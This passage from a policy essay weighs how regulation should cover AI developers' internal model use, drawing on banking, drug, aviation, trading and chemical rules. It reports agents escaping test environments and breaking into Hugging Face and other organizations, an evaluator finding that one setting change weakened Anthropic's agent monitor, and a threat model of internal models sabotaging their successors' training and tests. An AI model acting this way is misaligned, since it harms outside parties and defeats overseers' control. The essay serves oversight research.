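|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank models (US) | Use, under non-binding guidance | Nothing for being in-house, but generative and agentic AI is outside the guidance | The technology is new | Independent staff, then bank examiners |
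| Drug discovery software (US) | Use of its results as evidence about a drug | The FDA's draft guidance on AI | Trials test the drug later | Nobody checks the software, but the FDA reviews the drug |
| Drug factory software | Use in production | Nothing | No exemption, because patients may be next to find an error | The company's quality unit and inspectors |
| Laboratory tests (US) | Supply of a physical product | FDA review | Tests were once few, local and in expert hands; a court later held that they are not devices | Inspectors, who focus on how the laboratory operates |
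| Laboratory tests (EU) | Use | Outside review, on conditions | Some patients need a test that nobody sells | The hospital, with regulators able to ask for information |
| Software under the Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Supply to the market | Everything in the act | Nobody outside receives the software | Nobody, under this act |
| Trading software | Access to a market, or automated trading | Nothing | No exemption, because errors hit other traders | The firm, then its regulator |
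| Aircraft build tools | Reliance on output that nobody has verified | Qualification, if someone verifies the output | The check catches the tool's errors | The company's engineers and the aviation authority |
| AI Act (EU) | Use for AI systems; market placement for models | Possibly the duties on models | The use is purely internal and affects no outsider | The European Commission, for models |
| State AI laws (US) | Training a large model, with the main duties reserved for high-revenue developers | Public reports on each model | No outsider uses the model | The developer, plus an auditor in Illinois from 2028 |

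Few of these rules exempt a tool simply because its owner keeps it in-house. More often, a tool is exempt because something else protects the public, such as a clinical trial or an engineer who reads the code. Trading programs and factory software can hurt outsiders quickly and directly, and they get no exemption.

AI developers could borrow five reasons from these cases.

### Harm stays inside the firm

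The Cyber Resilience Act's gap for in-house software makes sense mainly if a company that writes bad software for itself suffers the consequences. The EMA gave a similar reason for treating drug discovery as low-risk.

AI developers do bear the losses from many of their own mistakes. If a model writes bad training code, it wastes only the developer's own chips. Even the Hugging Face break-in hurt OpenAI, which said it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes.

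But the test also harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in it. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models had attacked it. The immediate consequences were limited, though Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have done much more damage. Other developers have had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the live systems of three organizations, and one of Meta's models reportedly compromised another company.

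A developer could reply that all of these accidents happened during hacking tests, so the remedy is to isolate the tests better and leave ordinary internal use alone. This is partly right, because a model that tidies up code has no instruction to attack anything. But an agent doing everyday engineering may already have the internet access that the test environment was supposed to block, so it would have less to break through if it misbehaved. The argument that harm stays inside the firm holds for a model in a well-sealed environment, but not for an agent that can reach other people's systems.

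### A later checkpoint catches the errors

Drug discovery best illustrates this reason. Frontier models, like new drugs, go through tests before release, some of them run by outsiders. These tests could reveal a flaw that an internal model had introduced into its successor.

The comparison is weak. A model that the developer never releases may never reach the checkpoint, and one that it does release has already been used internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, though the period has been shorter for more recent models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from earlier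 access, but it is right about the timing.

An internal model may also help build the tests that models must pass, whereas a drug cannot affect the design of its own clinical trial. The risk-reporting guide warns that a rogue model could corrupt its successor's training data, the tests, or the AI systems that grade them, and that this sabotage could compound over time.

Developers could move the checkpoint earlier, as aircraft companies do when their engineers verify a tool's output before using it. This would be a real improvement for code, which can wait for a reviewer, but it would help with actions that take effect immediately only if the agent had to ask permission first.

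### The user is expert and motivated to find faults

The FDA was originally lenient towards hospital tests partly because hospitals had expert staff and doctors who could question an odd result. AI developers' employees are at least as expert in their own field. They use the models all day and have an interest in learning when one gives wrong answers.

Companies can still miss or ignore serious problems with their own systems. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, weeks before the models reached Hugging Face. Knight Capital's staff also missed warnings about the firm's faulty router.

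Outsiders can also notice flaws that insiders have stopped looking for. In March 2026, METR had one person spend three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing a single setting would cause the system to misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. Anthropic had good engineers and strong reason to want the monitor to work, but had not found this flaw.

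Employees, like the users of bank models, also have little reason to question a model whose results suit them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where researchers found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance.

Outsiders still can't replace the staff. METR could find the flaw only because Anthropic gave it access, and an outsider would need months to learn what some employees know. Employees' expertise is a good reason for them to check first, but not for them to be the only ones who check.

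### The scale is small

The FDA's leniency towards laboratory tests also depended on laboratories making them in small numbers, and the EU still bars hospitals from making their own tests on an industrial scale.

Internal AI use also involves relatively few people, but their number is a poor measure of how much an AI model does. A developer may have a few thousand employees and hundreds of millions of customers, yet each employee can run several agents at once, and a single internal model can write code for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

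Some internal use is small, however. If five researchers spend a week testing a new model on a few sealed-off machines, they don't need the same oversight as a company that has given the model control of its training runs. An exemption for small-scale work would be reasonable if legislators could find a way to measure scale.

### Oversight would cost more than it saves

The FDA made exceptions to its 2024 rule on laboratory tests partly to protect work that heavy regulation could discourage, and the AI Act's research exclusions also protect such work.

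The burden of oversight is the strongest of the five reasons when oversight means advance approval. If a regulator needed 30 days to approve each internal model and a developer retrained its model every week, the approved version would always be at least a month old. The delay would slow useful research, including safety research, while competitors in other countries carried on.

But most oversight is much less burdensome than that. A developer can keep logs, list its models and report accidents without stopping work. Money is also a smaller obstacle than it was for hospitals. Even the FDA's highest cost estimate for one test application is less than 1 percent of the revenue of any developer that California counts as large. Skilled staff are scarcer than money. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that hosting evaluators takes up the time of engineers, lawyers and managers, and that few organizations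 are qualified to do the work.

Kierans and colleagues argue that aviation's documentation and outside validation enabled innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. But aircraft take years to develop, so a month's delay matters less than it does in frontier AI. OpenAI's experience is more relevant. Restricting Astra reduced the company's total computing work only slightly, while the Hugging Face accident delayed its research. The burden of regulation is therefore a strong reason against requiring approval for every experiment, but a weak one against records, inspections and limits on the riskiest uses.

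### One training run under every regime

Suppose a developer has an unreleased model that writes the code to train its successor. The model also starts the training run, monitors it overnight and restarts it when it crashes. Engineers read only some of the code. The developer does not intend to sell the first model but hopes to sell the successor in six months.

Under the approach banks use, the developer would list the old model in an inventory and make a named person responsible for it. Independent staff would test it before the run and could stop the developer from using it. The model would rank near the top of the OCC's tiers because it can start expensive jobs by itself. Back-testing would be difficult because the developer will never know how the successor would have turned out with different code.

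Under drug discovery logic, the old model would be left alone and the effort would go into testing the successor. This fails if the old model can tamper with those tests or cause harm during the run. Under the stricter drug factory logic, the training code would be treated like a production record, which an independent quality unit must approve before anyone uses it, and the draft European annex would bar generative models from such a critical job. But nobody has a specification for a frontier model as complete as a drug manufacturer's specification for a tablet, so the quality unit could reject obvious mistakes without being able to say what a correct successor looks like.

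The exemptions for tests that laboratories make for their own use would lead to opposite results for AI developers in the United States and Europe. The American approach would require nothing of a developer that does not supply its model to anyone. Under the European approach, the developer would have to explain why no model already on the market could do the job well enough. That requirement is useful, since an older, better-tested model might be adequate. But a hospital justifies its test by a patient's need, whereas a developer could always answer that its newest model is faster.

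The Cyber Resilience Act would not cover the old model, and it would apply to the successor only when the successor became part of a product on sale, long after the training run had ended.

**Trading logic** would set hard limits on how many chips the old model may use, how much it may spend and what data it may send outside. Software would block any action beyond those limits, and staff could stop every job at once. Some of these controls are already spreading from trading algorithms to agents. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that FINRA warns brokers about agents that exceed their user's authority and expects human oversight of them. But limits on the size of an action would not catch one bad line of training code.

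Under **aircraft logic**, the developer would have to qualify the old model unless someone independently verified its output. Qualification would probably be at the strictest level, because the old model's errors could end up in the successor. The developer would also have to qualify any tool that helped build the old model, unless someone had checked that tool's output. If each generation of models helped train the next, the developer might have to go back several generations. Qualification also requires a statement of what the tool should do, which is unrealistic for a model that can attempt almost anything, and it would not protect outsiders from harm during the run.

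**The AI laws** were written for AI, so applying them takes no analogy, but they require less than several of the older regimes would. It is uncertain whether the EU's duties on models apply to the old model. California would expect the developer's safety framework to cover the old model's use and would receive a summary of any risk assessment. The developer would not need approval for the run from either the EU or California.

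### Research chemicals and dangerous pathogens

Some American rules exempt research only on conditions, and others apply before any research begins. Stix and colleagues describe an example of each.

A company that wants to manufacture a new chemical commercially must normally notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It is exempt if it makes the chemical only in small quantities and solely for research and development. An exempt company must use the information it has to assess the health risks, and must warn everyone who may come into contact with the chemical, including its own employees. The exemption ends if the quantity is no longer small or the company uses any of the chemical for another commercial purpose.

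Before a company can try out a new chemical on a limited group of customers, it must persuade the EPA that the trial poses no unreasonable risk. It must also state the maximum amount of the chemical it will make and the maximum number of people who may receive the chemical or be exposed to it.

The rules for certain pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, are much stricter. A laboratory must register with the government before it may possess them, even if it only plans to store them. To register, it needs plans for security, biological safety and emergencies, and must undergo a security risk assessment by the Attorney General.

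Exempting small quantities makes more sense for chemicals than for pathogens, because a virus can multiply and start an epidemic from a single vial, while a few grams of a new solvent can harm only a limited number of people. The pathogen rules reflect this by exempting small amounts of some toxins, such as ricin, while setting no minimum amount for Ebola.

A frontier model needs chips to run, so its developer can limit how much it runs, as a chemist can limit the size of a batch. But the model's file can be copied perfectly, and a thief needs only one copy. A quantity limit is therefore a sensible basis for exempting a model's early use, but not for exempting its developer from security rules.

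### What could count as a small quantity?

The EPA defines a "small" quantity as no more than is reasonably necessary for the research, not as a set number of grams. That test would not work for AI, because a developer can nearly always find a research use for more computing power.

The computing power used in training is the most familiar alternative, because the EU and several American states already use it to decide which models to regulate. But it measures how the developer made the model, so it stays the same whether five people or five thousand agents use it. It is also an unreliable guide to ability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the usual compute threshold.

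Kwon and Casper suggest a limit on cumulative inference compute, the total computing power a developer has used to run a model. This is closer to a limit on batch size. A developer could use a new model freely for early experiments, then take on further duties once it exceeded the limit. Such a limit is harder to manipulate than a definition of "research", and would restrict how much a developer could do with the model before meeting its security duties. Legislators would need to count closely related versions together, or a developer could reset the count by retraining the model slightly.

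Kwon and Casper accept that computing power may not track risk, since a model could use a lot of it to sort invoices and very little to break into a hospital's computers. The limit should therefore come with conditions on what the model can do. For example, an exemption might cover a model below the limit only if it has no internet access, cannot change important company systems and does not help train a successor the developer intends to use. Before starting, the developer would assess the risks and warn the staff involved, as a chemical company must.

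The model in the worked example would fail those conditions on its first day, however little computing power it used.

### Five ways to design the rules

A conditional exemption like this would still cover most early research. As with European hospital tests, a developer that broke the conditions would lose its exemption, while others would keep theirs. The weakness is that the developer first judges for itself whether it qualifies. If no outsider knows that the model exists, a mistaken or dishonest judgment may never be discovered.

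**Registration on possession** would tell the government which models exist. New York and Illinois will register developers, but not each of their models. A model register should not list every intermediate version, since a single training run can produce hundreds. It would be more manageable to register a model once it passes a set level of ability or when staff first use it for real work, though the second option depends more on use than on possession. Registration also has limited value if nobody acts on the information.

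**Standing supervision** means regular access for outside examiners, as at the largest banks. It suits models that change every week much better than an annual audit does. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes borrowing more from bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, including early warnings and safety buffers, to address risks that build up across developers' internal models. The early warnings are more promising than the buffers because, although a bank's spare capital can absorb a loss whatever caused it, no reserve could undo a theft or break-in at an AI developer. Supervision is also expensive and can fail, as it did when examiners at JPMorgan overlooked the London Whale trades.

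**Tiers by consequence** would concentrate that attention on the uses that could do the most harm. A model that sorts invoices would need little more than an entry on a list, while one that trains its successor would need independent review and tight permissions. The tiers should apply to combinations of models as well as to individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a very capable agent that has no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable alone, but connecting them could create a serious risk.

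Ball and Ramakrishnan propose **regulating the company as a whole**. They would apply duties to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. They argue mainly that a developer's risks depend on much more than its models, including how it vets employees and protects valuable algorithms. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually change because of what its manufacturer does later.

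This approach works especially well for internal use. A company would be covered whether or not it had released anything, and a spending threshold would catch the well-funded start-up that escapes SB 53 because it has no revenue. The developer would report regularly on any dangerous abilities in the models it was training, storing or using, so nobody would have to decide when an old model had become a new one. In the worked example, the developer would already be regulated, even if the successor was too small to be regulated separately.

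The duties could range from publishing basic information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose among these and say they may disagree about the details. Their proposal therefore mostly addresses whom to regulate, and the other four designs would still have to determine what those companies must do.

One objection is that a developer could split its spending among several companies to stay below the threshold. But courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that such a scheme would be easy to spot. A more serious problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that once a model's file is public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor. Both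 problems mainly concern models outside the largest developers, so they do little to weaken the case for regulating what happens inside those developers.

### AI has no bank examiners

Critics can fairly say that AI has nothing comparable to bank examination, which is more than a century old, but developers have begun to give outsiders access. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

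The larger difference between bank examiners and evaluators at an AI company is their power. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar at the University of Wyoming, points out that examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, restrict its growth or replace its managers, whereas the evaluators can only investigate and report. She adds that if the company chooses the evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, they resemble an internal compliance department. Her comments appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC report.

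The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long warned about the dangers of AI. A public agency could answer both criticisms if it chose the evaluators, received their unredacted findings and had the legal power to act on them. Experts are scarce, but the agency would not need to employ them all itself.

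### Secrets may leak

An evaluator with an employee's access could learn things valuable to a competitor or a thief, sometimes just by overhearing a conversation. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work can be safer than sending sensitive material elsewhere. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, for example, its inspectors work in a lockable room and can read the relevant systems but not change them. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. A similar rule might make evaluators less of a risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be free to join a competitor without a waiting period.

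Confidential information can also get out through the courts. Charnock and colleagues cite a case where a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If developers fear similar orders, they may show as little as possible to evaluators they let in voluntarily. A law that required access could also protect the resulting reports, as banking law protects examiners' findings.

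### Research is hard to separate from operations

A model that trains its successor is doing research and running an important company system at the same time. A rule that exempts "research" but regulates "operations" will therefore lead to disputes over which term covers such a model.

Kwon and Casper suggest looking instead at whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive systems and whether it runs with weaker safeguards. A regulator would still depend heavily on the developer to report these facts, but it could check some of them against records of the model's permissions. It is much easier to establish that an agent can start a training run than why the developer wanted it to.

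### Strict release rules may keep models inside

If releasing a model brings audits, public reports and delays, while using it internally brings almost nothing, some developers will release less. Customers would lose access to useful models, and the public would know less about the most capable ones. This is a good argument against strict rules that apply only at release, but a weak one against oversight of internal use, because such oversight would reduce the advantage of keeping a model internal.

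Equal treatment would not remove every motive for secrecy, since a developer may still prefer not to sell its best research tool to competitors. Kwon and Casper mention a stronger incentive, stopping a developer from releasing models until it shows that its internal use complies with the rules. This would put pressure on a company that depends on sales, but not on one that has decided it can earn more by keeping its best model to itself, so regulators would also need penalties that do not depend on a release.
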